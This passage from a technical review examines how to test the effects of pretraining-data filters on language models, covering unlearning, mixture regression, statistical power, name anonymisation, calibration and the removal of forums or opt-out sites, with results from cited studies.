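Unlearning needs no new pretraining. In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) applied it to 48 collections of text using Llama-2-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter model. For each collection, they sampled 2,000 texts and trained the model in reverse, so that each step made those texts less probable. Whenever the model got worse at predicting other text, they trained it normally on a fresh sample of that text until it recovered, then resumed unlearning.

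To decide when to stop altering the model, the researchers cut the target texts into pieces, shuffled the pieces and measured how badly the original model predicted the result. Once the altered model predicted the intact texts equally badly, they treated the source as forgotten.

Unlearning by this rule probably removes too much, perhaps far more than the source taught. A model that had never seen a forum would still predict its posts much better than it would predict shuffled fragments, because it would know English and have read similar conversations elsewhere.

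Zhao and colleagues' results suggest such damage. The original model scored 48.5% on Social IQa, and all 48 altered models scored lower. Forgetting books lowered the score to 43.3%, and forgetting the question-and-answer site StackExchange lowered it to 43.4%. The largest drop, to 39.8%, came from forgetting code from GitHub. Code seems unlikely to be the main source of a model's knowledge about why people get upset or what they will do next, so much of the drop may reflect general damage to the model.

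Zhao and colleagues checked for side effects. When they made the model forget Wikipedia's mathematics articles, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 5.6 to 28.1 on mathematics and from 5.5 to 10.6 on physics. It also rose by 12% on history and 15% on psychology, which they describe as unaffected. Without models trained from scratch to compare against, unlearning is best used to shortlist sources for a proper ablation.

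### Predicting the effect from many small models

The fourth design, mixture regression, estimates the effects of many kinds of text at once. Wettig and colleagues used it in WebOrganizer, their system for sorting web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. One format covers comment sections and discussion forums, and another covers question-and-answer forums. They ran the procedure separately for topics and formats:

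1. They drew 512 random mixtures, each with different proportions of the 24 categories.
2. They trained a model with 50 million parameters on one billion tokens of each mixture.
3. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to questions from MMLU and HellaSwag. Models this small answer few questions correctly, but the probability they give the right answer still varies with the training text.
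4. They fitted a boosted-tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Given a mixture's proportions, it predicts the score of a language model trained on that mixture.
5. They used the boosted-tree model to search millions of untried mixtures for the best one. They limited how far any category could grow, so that they wouldn't run out of documents, and penalised mixtures that strayed far from the original corpus.
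6. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the chosen mixture to see whether it beat one trained on the original proportions.

Training the 512 small models took about 360 H100 hours, roughly as much as training two of the larger ones. On 50 mixtures left out of the fitting, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ordering. This check covered only other tiny models, and Wettig and colleagues warn that the method's recommendations are sensitive to noise and may not transfer to larger models.

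A developer could use the same fitted model to predict the effect of removing all forum text. Many of the random mixtures contain almost no text of a given format, so the prediction wouldn't have to extrapolate far. But the method only works for filters that remove whole categories. Masking names changes the text inside every category and leaves the proportions almost the same, so the regression can't measure its effect. The best mixture also depends on the chosen test, and a developer who fits the regression to scores on exam questions may end up removing text that models need for social reasoning.

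### What replaces the removed text

When a filter removes forum text, either the model trains on fewer tokens or other text fills the gap. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion tokens of forum posts and 90 billion of other text. The scores in this table are invented:

| Training text | Social test | Fact test |
|---|---|---|
| 90 billion other + 10 billion forum | 42% | 32% |
| 90 billion other | 40% | 31% |
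| 90 billion other + 10 billion encyclopedia | 41% | 33% |

Removing the forum posts without replacing them lowers the model's score by two points on the social test and one point on the fact test. Replacing them with encyclopedia articles lowers the social score by one point and raises the fact score by one. Both comparisons are correct, but the first measures what the model loses without the posts, while the second measures whether the posts were more useful than the articles. The gain on the fact test comes from the articles, but someone who saw only the second comparison might attribute it to the filter.

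Most published ablations replace the filtered text with other text, because researchers fix the number of training tokens and have more text than they need. Fan and colleagues' opt-out filter removed 8% of the corpus, but they trained both the filtered and unfiltered models on 100 billion tokens. The filtered model therefore trained on about eight billion tokens from other pages in place of the blocked ones. They found almost no loss in general knowledge, which means that the blocked pages were about as useful as their replacements. This doesn't show that a model learns nothing from the blocked pages.

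A developer with more text than the training run can use should replace the text the filter removes with whatever text would take its place in practice. A developer who trains on all available text, as may happen in a language with little text online, should train the filtered model on fewer tokens. If that developer would repeat the remaining text to make up the difference, the experiment should repeat it too.

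### How large a difference has to be

Small differences between test scores often arise by chance. Social IQa's public validation set has 1,954 questions, and models of around a billion parameters tend to get just over 40% right. For a model at 42%, the standard error, which measures how much the score would vary with a different set of similar questions, is

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 1,954) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points.

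The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times that of a single score, or about 1.6 points. To be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, the difference must be at least 1.96 times that, or 3.1 points. A filter that truly lowers the score by 3.1 points would produce a difference that large only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss, the true loss would have to be about 4.4 points.

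A paired comparison can detect smaller differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, since both answer the same easy and hard questions. The result then depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are 391 of these, a fifth of the total, a split of 215 to 176 is just enough to be statistically significant. That is a gap of two percentage points, instead of the 3.1 needed without pairing.

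Neither calculation accounts for luck in training. Two models trained on the same corpus still differ if they start from different random parameters or see the text in a different order. Researchers control both with a number called a seed. Magnusson and colleagues found that, on most tests, scores of their billion-parameter models varied between seeds with a standard deviation as high as two points for some corpora. Pairing the questions can't remove this variation, but averaging over several seeds reduces it. With a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two corpora would have to be at least:

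| Runs per corpus | Smallest difference that excludes chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 points |
| 3 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 2.9 points |

The figure for one run assumes that the developer already knows the standard deviation. The others allow for estimating it from the runs themselves.

Fan and colleagues' results include a difference that is probably due to luck. On WinoGrande, which asks whom or what a word in a sentence refers to, the model trained without the blocked sites scored 57.5% and the one trained with them scored 52.2%. That gap would pass an unpaired test, but there is no obvious reason why removing news and medical sites would help with this task. Fan and colleagues trained one model per corpus and ran ten such tests. If the filter had no real effect, ten independent tests would still have a 40% chance of producing at least one difference that passes the 95% threshold.

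Reported error margins can also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations understate standard errors by 40% to 60%. One cause is treating related items, such as several wordings of the same question, as independent. The remedy is to treat each group of related items as a unit, which software such as *evalci* (2026) does for paired comparisons.

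Noise matters even more when a developer wants to show that a filter is harmless. With a margin of error of 3.1 points, two equal scores are still compatible with a loss of three points. The developer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, then claim harmlessness only if the confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, excludes any larger loss.

### What small models say about large ones

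Developers mostly use small models to choose between corpora, not to predict the final model's scores. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes using models with 1.7 billion parameters to choose data for one with 30 billion, and states that the aim was not to predict the larger model's absolute performance.

Comparing corpora with small models can even lead researchers to choose the worse one. Magnusson and colleagues ranked their 25 corpora using models with 150 million parameters, and in about 80% of pairs, the corpus that did better also did better at a billion parameters. Many of those corpora differ greatly, but a corpus and a lightly filtered copy are much more alike, so a small-model comparison would probably identify the better one less often.

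Training settings can also change which corpus looks better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained models with 125 million parameters on a web corpus and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original corpus did better at one learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. Ideally, a developer would tune the learning rate separately for each corpus, but that takes many runs. Wang and colleagues instead trained the small models at a learning rate about 30 times lower than usual, and the resulting ranking of 23 corpora closely matched the ranking from tuned models with a billion parameters. They ranked corpora by how well the models predicted a general collection of text, so the method may not work for a narrow ability such as social reasoning.

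Even a noise-free ablation on models the size of Wettig and colleagues', with 1.4 billion parameters, is weak evidence about the largest models. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that changes in training text affected models similarly when the smaller one used up to 175 times less computing power, but that models 370 times smaller tended to be poor predictors. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Apertus used, would take about 25,000 times as much computing power as Wettig and colleagues' models.

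An experiment on a small model could underestimate or overestimate a filter's effect on a large one. Fan and colleagues point out that larger models memorise more readily, so a small model may show no loss of rare facts because it would not have learned them even from unfiltered data. A large model may also lose less than a small one because it can learn the same things from the rest of a bigger corpus.

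Models with a billion parameters barely have some abilities, so a filter can't lower their scores on those abilities much. On Social IQa, for example, Fan and colleagues' models scored 40% to 42%, while guessing among the three options gives 33%. Magnusson and colleagues found Social IQa results hard to predict from smaller models at every size they tried. On several other tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, their predictions were more reliable when they used the probability the model gave to the right answer instead of the share of questions it got right.

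### Whether the difference survives post-training

All these experiments tested base models, while most people use models after post-training. A difference in tone could disappear if post-training teaches both models to write the same way. Missing facts seem less likely to return, because post-training rarely covers the same subjects. Post-training examples also contain conversations, which could partly replace the forum text that a filter removed.

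These are guesses, but a developer can test them by giving the filtered and unfiltered models identical post-training and comparing them again. If the gap closes, the developer should also try questions unlike the post-training examples, because the models may still differ on those.

### A protocol for testing a filter

1. Use the audit to choose one or two main tests. Before training, write down the largest acceptable loss on each, and what text, if any, will replace what the filter removes.
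2. Look for released models that already answer the question. If the filter removes whole kinds of page, consider a mixture regression to find out which ones matter most.
3. Build an unfiltered corpus, a filtered one and a filtered one with replacement text. Search the filtered versions for copies of the removed text.
4. Train models of about a billion parameters with at least three seeds per corpus, or five if the main test is noisy. Nine runs like Wettig and colleagues' would take about 1,650 H100 hours. Repeat one comparison at a different learning rate to see whether the result holds.
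5. Check the method itself. Two sets of unfiltered runs should show no difference, and a deliberately severe filter should show a clear loss.
6. Compare answers question by question, group related questions, and include the variation between seeds in the margin of error.
7. Repeat the most important comparison with the largest models the budget allows, both before and after identical post-training.

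## Removing names and identifiers: factual knowledge and calibration

Masking email addresses and phone numbers does not seem to have any effect that ordinary tests can measure. Masking names matters far more, because most of the facts a model learns are about people, places and organisations. A model trained without names recalls almost nothing from memory, though it may get better at answering from documents in its prompt. A privacy filter that masks only the names of private people falls between these extremes, and no published experiment tests exactly this case.

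### Masking contact details

The direct evidence on contact details comes from Dolma, where Soldaini and colleagues found no difference in test scores between masking and removal, as they expected, because the filter affects so few documents. Each test model was trained on 150 billion tokens of web text, which would come from some 226 million pages at Dolma's average of about 660 tokens per page. At a masking rate of 0.02%, only about 45,000 of those pages would contain a masked identifier.

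None of the tests requires knowing anyone's contact details, so they don't measure the one kind of knowledge that masking should remove. The result is still good evidence that masking contact details does no general harm, but we can't extend it to names, which are far more common. In C4, Presidio flagged almost four names per document, though many of these were false alarms.

### Replacing every name

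*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most drastic experiment. Before pretraining, the researchers replaced named entities of every kind, including people, places, organisations, nationalities, products, events and book titles. They did this to make models answer from documents in the prompt instead of from memory, which may be out of date, and not to protect privacy. The results are therefore proxy evidence for the effects of a privacy filter, but they show what happens when a filter removes nearly all names.

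A detector labels each name by type, and a program replaces it with the type and a number. The invented forum post about Dana would begin like this:

> My sister PERSON17 quit her job at a clinic in GPE52 and Mum hasn't spoken to her since. PERSON17 thinks she's furious. I think she's scared, because she keeps quoting PERSON88 at us about the workhouse.

GPE is the detector's label for countries, cities and states. Within a document, the same name always gets the same placeholder, so a reader can follow Dana through the post and tell her from Dickens. PERSON88 may refer to someone else in another document, so the model can't use that label to connect facts about Dickens across documents. The program leaves dates, amounts and pronouns unchanged. It doesn't link different forms of a name, so "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" usually get different placeholders.

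Cohen and colleagues checked 50 documents by hand and estimate that the detector found about 87% of names and missed the other 13%. A typical fact links two names, such as a person and a birthplace. If the detector missed names independently, both would survive in fewer than 2% of sentences that state such facts.

The researchers trained models in matched pairs, one on the original text and one on the anonymised text, with the same architecture, settings and number of tokens. They trained five pairs, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, on 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news. They trained two more pairs, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 and 20 billion tokens of more varied text. Because all these models were trained on so little text, they then fine-tuned each one on each test's training questions.

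### Recall from memory and from documents

The table gives results for the pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 2.5 billion tokens. LAMA tests whether a model can complete statements of fact, such as where someone was born. SQuAD and Natural Questions contain questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. FEVER tests whether a model can judge if evidence supports a claim, and HaluBench tests whether it can judge if an answer is faithful to its source. FEVER scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, and the other scores are the percentage of correct answers.

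| Test | Original text | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, from memory | 34.7 | 3.9 |
| SQuAD, from memory | 33.4 | 1.8 |
| LAMA, with evidence | 43.2 | 48.5 |
| SQuAD, with evidence | 55.9 | 59.8 |
| Natural Questions, with evidence | 16.3 | 19.2 |
| FEVER, with evidence | 86.9 | 94.7 |
| HaluBench, with evidence | 64.3 | 74.7 |

The collapse in recall does not seem to come from anonymising the test questions. Cohen and colleagues normally anonymise the questions too, which would make recall impossible, because no model could remember where PERSON184 was born. But in another experiment, they took a model trained on original text and continued its pretraining on anonymised text, and its average on the two memory tests fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. It could hardly have scored that well without seeing whom the questions were about, which suggests that the questions answered from memory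 kept their names. The same experiment shows that anonymising only the later part of pretraining leaves most earlier knowledge in place.

Recall fell roughly in proportion to the share of names replaced. When the researchers replaced half of the detected mentions, the average score on the memory tests dropped from 34.1% to 20.9%. It fell to 9.0% when they replaced three quarters and to 2.9% when they replaced all of them. If a filter misses half the names in a corpus, a model would therefore still learn much of the information in it about people, especially facts that appear on many pages.

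When the prompt included evidence, the anonymised model did better in all seven pairs, on every test in the table. It also did better when the evidence came from a search engine. In the pair trained on 10 billion tokens, each model received the five Wikipedia passages that best matched each question. On Natural Questions, the anonymised model scored 44.9 and the model trained on original text scored 35.7.

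A model that has learned associations with a name may answer from those associations instead of the passage. In one example, the models had to judge the claim that Taylor Swift wrote a song about artificial intelligence, using evidence that neither supported nor refuted it. The model trained on original text called the claim false. The anonymised model, which saw a placeholder instead of Swift's name, correctly answered that there was not enough information.

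Other ways of corrupting the text helped much less. Swapping each name for a random one of the same type raised the search score on Natural Questions only to 38.1, and masking random words raised it to 36.9. The benefit seems to come from hiding who someone is while still showing which mentions refer to the same person.

The anonymised models also gained about five points on CommonsenseQA, which is harder to explain because its questions mostly concern everyday objects and behaviour. One question, about how people show that they agree with someone, contains no name to replace. Less reliance on memorised facts about names can't easily explain a gain on this test. One possible reason is that a placeholder takes a single token while a name often takes several, so the same number of tokens may cover more text. If that explains the gain, some of the gains on the other tests may also have little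 to do with reading evidence more carefully.

Training loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, would have given the opposite impression. At 10 billion tokens, it was 0.82 on the original text and 2.14 on the anonymised text. "Barack Obama was born in" gives a strong clue to the next word, while "PERSON74 was born in" gives almost none. Comparing the two models' losses, each on its own corpus, therefore mainly shows that the anonymised corpus is harder to predict.

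### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of 100 answers that a model gives with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. Researchers often summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

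ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here, n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 90%, and 48 of them (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 with an average confidence of 60%, and 22 of them (55%) are right. The ECE is

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08,

so confidence and accuracy differ by eight percentage points on average.

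A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is 70% confident in every answer and gets 70% of them right has an ECE of zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

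| Training tokens | ECE, original text | ECE, names replaced | AUROC, original text | AUROC, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.742 | 0.781 |
| 10 billion | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.756 | 0.795 |
| 20 billion | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.768 | 0.806 |

Replacing names reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by over a quarter at every corpus size. More training text also improved calibration, both with and without name replacement, and the difference in ECE shrank from 0.037 to 0.028. The researchers leave open whether any advantage would remain after training on trillions of tokens.

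Part of the improvement may come from the confidence measure, which was the probability of the answer's first token. A placeholder is a single token, so this probability covers the whole name, but a real name usually has several tokens. If a passage mentions John Adams and John Jay, a model may be almost certain that the answer starts with "John" without knowing which John is right. That makes the model trained on original text look overconfident. The anonymised models also answered more questions correctly, which lowers the ECE of an overconfident model even if its confidence stays the same. But higher accuracy alone would not explain why AUROC also rose.

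The researchers also tested whether the models could use their confidence to decide when to abstain. On LAMA with evidence, a model answered only if its confidence exceeded a threshold chosen using separate questions. Averaged over the five smaller-corpus pairs, 41.6% of the answers from models trained on original text were right, compared with 59.0% from anonymised models. Recall, the share of all questions that a model answered correctly, was 24.9% for the original-text models and 28.0% for the anonymised ones. By these figures, the anonymised models got more questions right while attempting fewer, about 47% compared with 60%.

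The anonymised models kept their advantage after the researchers trained all the models to abstain. The researchers fine-tuned each model on half of the training questions, had it answer the rest, and replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know the answer" for a second round of fine-tuning. The average F1 score was then 34.1 for the anonymised models and 28.0 for the others. (The paper's text gives lower averages, but these match the individual results.) In the search tests, the anonymised models also abstained more often, for example on 19% of Natural Questions, compared with 11% for the others.

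All the ECE and AUROC figures come from questions with evidence in the prompt. A user who asks a chatbot about a local councillor usually supplies none. If a filter removed the councillor's name from the training text, the model might reply "I don't know" or generate a false biography. The experiment doesn't measure which is more likely. Cohen and colleagues warn that their models may do worse when no good document is available.

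### How a privacy filter would differ

A privacy filter would not need to remove most of what this experiment removed. It could keep the names of countries, companies, wars and novels, along with facts such as capitals and authors. Almost every sentence in an encyclopedia contains a name of some kind, so the fall from 34.7% to 3.9% is far larger than we should expect from masking only people's names.

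People would also use the models differently from Cohen and colleagues, who anonymise each prompt with the same program that prepared the training text, then put the real names back into the answer. An ordinary chatbot receives real names, and a model that has seen only placeholders may handle them badly. When the researchers gave an anonymised model natural text, its FEVER score fell from 93.8 to 89.6, while its scores on four other tests changed by less than two points. Several of the scores don't match the paper's main results, which makes this check less reassuring. The model scored 69.2% on CommonsenseQA, for example, when no model in the main comparison exceeded 48.3%. The paper also gives no score in this check for a model trained on original text.

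The models were also fine-tuned for each test on hundreds or thousands of examples of the exact task with placeholders in the text, whereas an assistant has to deal with whatever users ask. They are tiny by current standards, and Apertus was trained on 750 times as much text as the largest run here.

### Removing only private people's names

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to a test of whether removing only some names damages knowledge about everyone else. It studies whether facts learned in English carry over to Persian, so it is proxy evidence too. The researchers continued pretraining an English model with 572 million parameters on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian web text. For other copies of the model, they first removed sentences about 437 chosen subjects, such as scientists, countries and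 Persian historical figures. They then tested 500 facts about those subjects, each with one right answer and four plausible wrong ones.

| Removed from the Persian text | Share of tokens removed | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 46.6% |
| Sentences that name both the subject and the answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| All sentences that name the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Random sentences that name no subject or answer | 7.8% | 47.2% |

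Removing a similar amount of unrelated text did no harm, so the loss came from the missing mentions, not the smaller corpus. Accuracy on the same questions in English barely fell, from 52.6% to 51.6%, when all the Persian mentions were removed. If a privacy filter works the same way, the model should mainly lose facts about the people whose names the filter removes. But Oji and colleagues did not test facts about subjects they left in the text, so they could not have detected damage to those facts. They also deleted whole sentences, which removes more information than masking only the names.

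Removing every sentence that stated a fact outright reduced the model's factual recall less than half as much as removing every mention of the subject. The researchers suspect that the model pieced the facts together from neighbouring sentences, for example when one names a scientist and the next names a city. A privacy filter that removes only the sentence containing a sensitive detail may therefore leave the detail recoverable from the rest of the page. Facts can also carry over from another language. Without any Persian mentions of a subject, the model answered 39.9% of the Persian questions correctly when it knew the answer in English, compared with 24.4% when it didn't. A filter that recognises names in only one language could therefore let the model learn some facts from text in other languages, though almost nothing carried over for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions.

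A filter aimed at private people should remove little knowledge about famous ones. People whose status is unclear are harder to handle. Riabi, Mahamdi and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Cloaked Classifiers*, for which they anonymised posts about extremism by hand. They kept the names of politicians, journalists, authors and influencers with a large following, but struggled to decide about little-known authors and about journalists at small news sites. For people who had died, they kept the names of public figures but replaced those of private victims.

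A filter for billions of pages has to make such choices automatically. The tool built for *POLygraph* (2024), a collection of Polish news and social media posts, keeps a name only if it appears in an index of public figures drawn from DBpedia, a database based on Wikipedia. A rule like this protects knowledge about anyone with an entry, but it would mask a mayor or a researcher without one, and would leave a private person exposed if they shared a name with a footballer. The model would therefore lose the most knowledge about people who are known mainly in one town or profession, and about regions and groups that Wikipedia covers poorly. Those losses would hardly affect scores on LAMA or MMLU. A developer could find them by writing questions about people at several levels of fame, from heads of state to local officials, and comparing matched models at each level.

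Riabi and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to rate how strongly a post calls for action, using text in which they had replaced only private names and other private details. Tested on the original posts, the model scored 64.8 in English after training on the anonymised text and 64.6 after training on the original. In French, the scores were 64.0 and 65.7, a difference well within the variation between seeds. The replacements therefore didn't clearly hurt performance on this task, but the model had already learned about public figures in its earlier pretraining, and the task doesn't require facts about anyone.

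### Clinical records without patients' names

Hospitals have a stronger reason than most organizations to remove names, and medical researchers have tested privacy filters directly, mostly with BERT models. These models learn by filling in missing words and are usually used to classify text rather than write it.

*End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* (Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis, 2024) compares two BERT models for Swedish clinical text. Both started from the same general model and continued pretraining on about 2.8 billion words of hospital records. For one model, a program first replaced personal details in the records with realistic substitutes, for example by swapping names for others of the same gender and moving dates by a week or two. The researchers then fine-tuned 300 versions of the models on five tasks, such as assigning diagnosis codes and recognising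 drug side effects.

The model pretrained on real records did not do significantly better in any comparison because of its pretraining data. The model pretrained on records with substitutes was sometimes slightly ahead, with an F1 score of 0.835 instead of 0.821 on diagnosis codes. Vakili and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that substitutes improve pretraining in general, since they had only one pretrained model of each kind. A diagnosis rarely depends on the patient's name, so these tasks are among the least likely to suffer from the substitutions, and none of them tests what the models remember about people.

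In *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025) found that removing identifiers made models worse at predicting missing words but not at classifying medical records. They continued training BERT-type models on American discharge summaries, replacing names, dates and other direct identifiers with "X". The largest model's accuracy at filling in missing words fell from 0.83 to 0.79. The researchers attributed this to the missing context, and accuracy stayed high when they left identifiers visible but never had the model predict them. On two classification tasks, identifying conditions related to obesity and whether patients smoked, all versions had the same F1 scores to two decimal places. A developer who tests only such classifications could miss a change in how well the model predicts text.

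The privacy gain from replacing names was also small. Boutet and colleagues tried to identify patients whose records the largest model had learned from, using rare words that appeared in only one patient's records. At a false alarm rate of 1%, they identified 31% of patients from the model trained on unaltered text and 27% from the one trained without direct identifiers. Their attack assumes access to the training records, so an outsider would find it harder.

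### Placeholders in prompts

Companies also anonymise the prompts users send to a trained model, and the effects can be mistaken for those of a training filter. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, tested five models from 2024 on eleven benchmarks, using both the original questions and versions with numbered placeholders in place of names and other details. The models had all learned from ordinary text, so any loss in performance came from anonymising the prompts.

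The largest losses were on RGB, a test of answering questions from retrieved documents. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 0.82 to 0.38. On every other benchmark, no model lost more than 0.10. Cohen and colleagues found gains with retrieved passages and similar placeholders, but their models had seen placeholders throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, while the models in this test had to interpret up to dozens of them without such training. Telling GPT-4o mini that its prompt was anonymised didn't help.

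The anonymiser also removed information that wasn't private. In a question about what happens during a solar eclipse, it replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with placeholders, and the model picked the wrong answer. In a medical question, it replaced three of the four answer options. Some of the loss therefore comes from the detector flagging too much.

Four of the five models improved on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, rising from 0.70 to 0.78. Deußer and colleagues suggest that without a familiar name, a model is less likely to repeat a false claim it has memorised about that name. That would fit the Taylor Swift example, but they didn't test it, and rewording a question can also change a score by accident.

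The same researchers compared kinds of placeholder on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories. GPT-4o mini scored 0.73 with the original text, 0.70 when each person or place had a distinct number, 0.58 when all members of a category shared one label, and 0.52 when a single marker replaced everything. A model might have similar trouble learning from forum threads if every name became the same placeholder, though nobody has trained matched models to find out.

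### Forums and calibration

None of these experiments removes forums, so they don't show how excluding them would affect calibration. It might have an effect because forum users often write "I think" or "not sure, but", and others correct them, whereas encyclopedias state most facts without expressing doubt. A model trained without forums would see fewer examples of people admitting uncertainty or changing their minds. That might change how it words its answers without changing how well its probabilities match its accuracy, so the two need separate tests.

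A developer could easily check the probabilities with the models that Magnusson and colleagues trained on Dolma with and without Reddit. The developer could give both the same multiple-choice questions, treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, and compare ECE and AUROC across seeds. Testing how the models express doubt in words would take more work, because both would first need identical post-training.

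## Removing forums and social media: general knowledge and skills

Researchers have trained models without whole groups of websites, mostly to study licences, opt-outs or the value of different sources. These models lost little general knowledge, apparently because other pages covered most of the same facts. They lost more medical and everyday practical knowledge. None of the experiments isolates the effect of leaving out a social forum such as Reddit. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that removed other sources, or that removed forums along with much else.

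### Removing one group of sources at a time

Longpre and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to removing social media. They sorted the Pile's 22 sources into nine groups, then trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the full corpus and nine more, each with a different group removed. They fine-tuned every model on Natural Questions to teach it to answer questions, then tested it on 27 sets of questions sorted by subject. The table gives the change in F1 score, in points, relative to the model trained on everything.

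| Group removed | Share of corpus | Web questions | Common sense | Academic questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 1.2% | −3.7 | −3.5 | +3.5 | +0.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −5.3 | −4.4 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Books | 6.9% | −6.3 | −6.5 | −1.6 | −2.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | −4.1 | −5.8 | +0.6 | −1.4 |
| Legal | 9.0% | −2.9 | −2.6 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Academic papers | 12.9% | −2.5 | −1.1 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
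| PubMed (biomedical articles) | 14.9% | −3.0 | −5.9 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Code and maths | 19.1% | −3.1 | −5.8 | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −6.2 | −8.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |

The "social" group combined film subtitles, YouTube subtitles, proceedings of the European Parliament, emails from the energy company Enron, posts from Hacker News, and chat logs in which people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. It contained no Reddit posts or advice forums. Only Hacker News and the Ubuntu logs resemble a forum, and both are mainly about technology. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a model would lose without family-advice threads or posts from a social network.

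Removing this group raised the average score by 0.4 points. The model lost 3.5 points on common sense and 3.7 on web questions, but gained 3.5 on academic questions, which are largely about school science. It is hard to see why subtitles and old emails would make a model worse at school science, so that gain may be noise, in which case the losses of about the same size could be noise too.

The effects on biomedical questions are easier to believe, because the missing text matches the subject of the questions and the losses are much larger than those from other removals. Removing PubMed lowered scores by 5.8 points and removing Common Crawl lowered them by 4.6, while no other removal lowered them by more than 1.2.

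### Lost conversation does not explain the fall in common sense

The common-sense score averages three tests: CommonsenseQA, Social IQa and PIQA, in which the model picks which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work. All nine removals lowered this score, and six lowered it by more than removing the social group did, so the drop after removing the social group doesn't show that the model got worse because it had read less conversation. Removing biomedical articles from PubMed, which contain hardly any conversation, lowered the score by 5.9 points. Removing code and maths lowered it by 5.8, but that group also includes the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, so PubMed is the cleaner comparison.

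Losses did not grow with the amount of text removed. Removing academic papers, which made up 12.9% of the corpus, lowered scores by 1.1 points, while removing Wikipedia, which made up 2.1%, lowered them by 4.4. The loss per percent of the corpus removed is therefore not good evidence that conversation is unusually valuable per token, even though it was almost three points for the tiny social group and only 0.4 for PubMed.

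The pattern may arise because all nine comparisons share a baseline. Longpre and colleagues trained the full-corpus model once, and if it scored four points too high on common sense by chance, every removal would seem to lower the score by about four points. Dividing that drop by each group's size would then make the smallest groups look the most valuable. They acknowledge that they ran each experiment only once, because of the computing required.

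They favour a different reading, that models benefit from variety, and they advise developers not to omit any source. Other evidence shows a source can help with tasks outside its own subject. Soldaini and colleagues trained models on web text with 0%, 5% or 15% code. The model without code failed every task in bAbI, a set of simple puzzles such as working out where a character in a story has ended up, and adding code improved the results. So the loss from removing code may be real. On either reading, the 3.5 points don't show that conversation has a special role.

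The fall on web questions has the same weakness, since all nine removals lowered that score too, by 2.5 to 6.3 points. The web and common-sense categories also overlap, because CommonsenseQA counts towards both. The published figures are averages, so they can't show whether Social IQa fell more than the other two common-sense tests.

### Complying with opt-outs

Fan and colleagues tested opt-out compliance directly. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without the blocked sites averaged 42.8% on ten standard tests, and the one trained with them averaged 42.5%. This small lead depends on WinoGrande, where the gap was probably luck. On the other nine tests, the model trained without the blocked sites averaged 41.1% and the other averaged 41.4%. Neither difference is large enough to matter.

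Fan and colleagues then tested what would happen if every news publisher opted out. They removed 1,158 news sites from the compliant corpus, roughly another 4% of its tokens, and trained a third model, which averaged 42.6%. It also did no worse on questions about facts that change over time or on political claims, where they had expected news articles to help most.

The losses appeared in narrower tests. On Pinocchio, which groups factual questions by type, the compliant model did worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on claims that someone had altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that tables and lists are common on the blocked science and medical sites, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. They did not test either explanation separately.

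They studied medical knowledge by adding blocked sites back during the cooldown. These are the results after 1.7 trillion tokens, as percentages of correct answers:

| Blocked sites added back | PubMedQA (biomedical research) | Pinocchio (public health and science) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| News | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| Medical | 63.0 | 46.9 |
| Maths and science | 61.6 | 45.6 |

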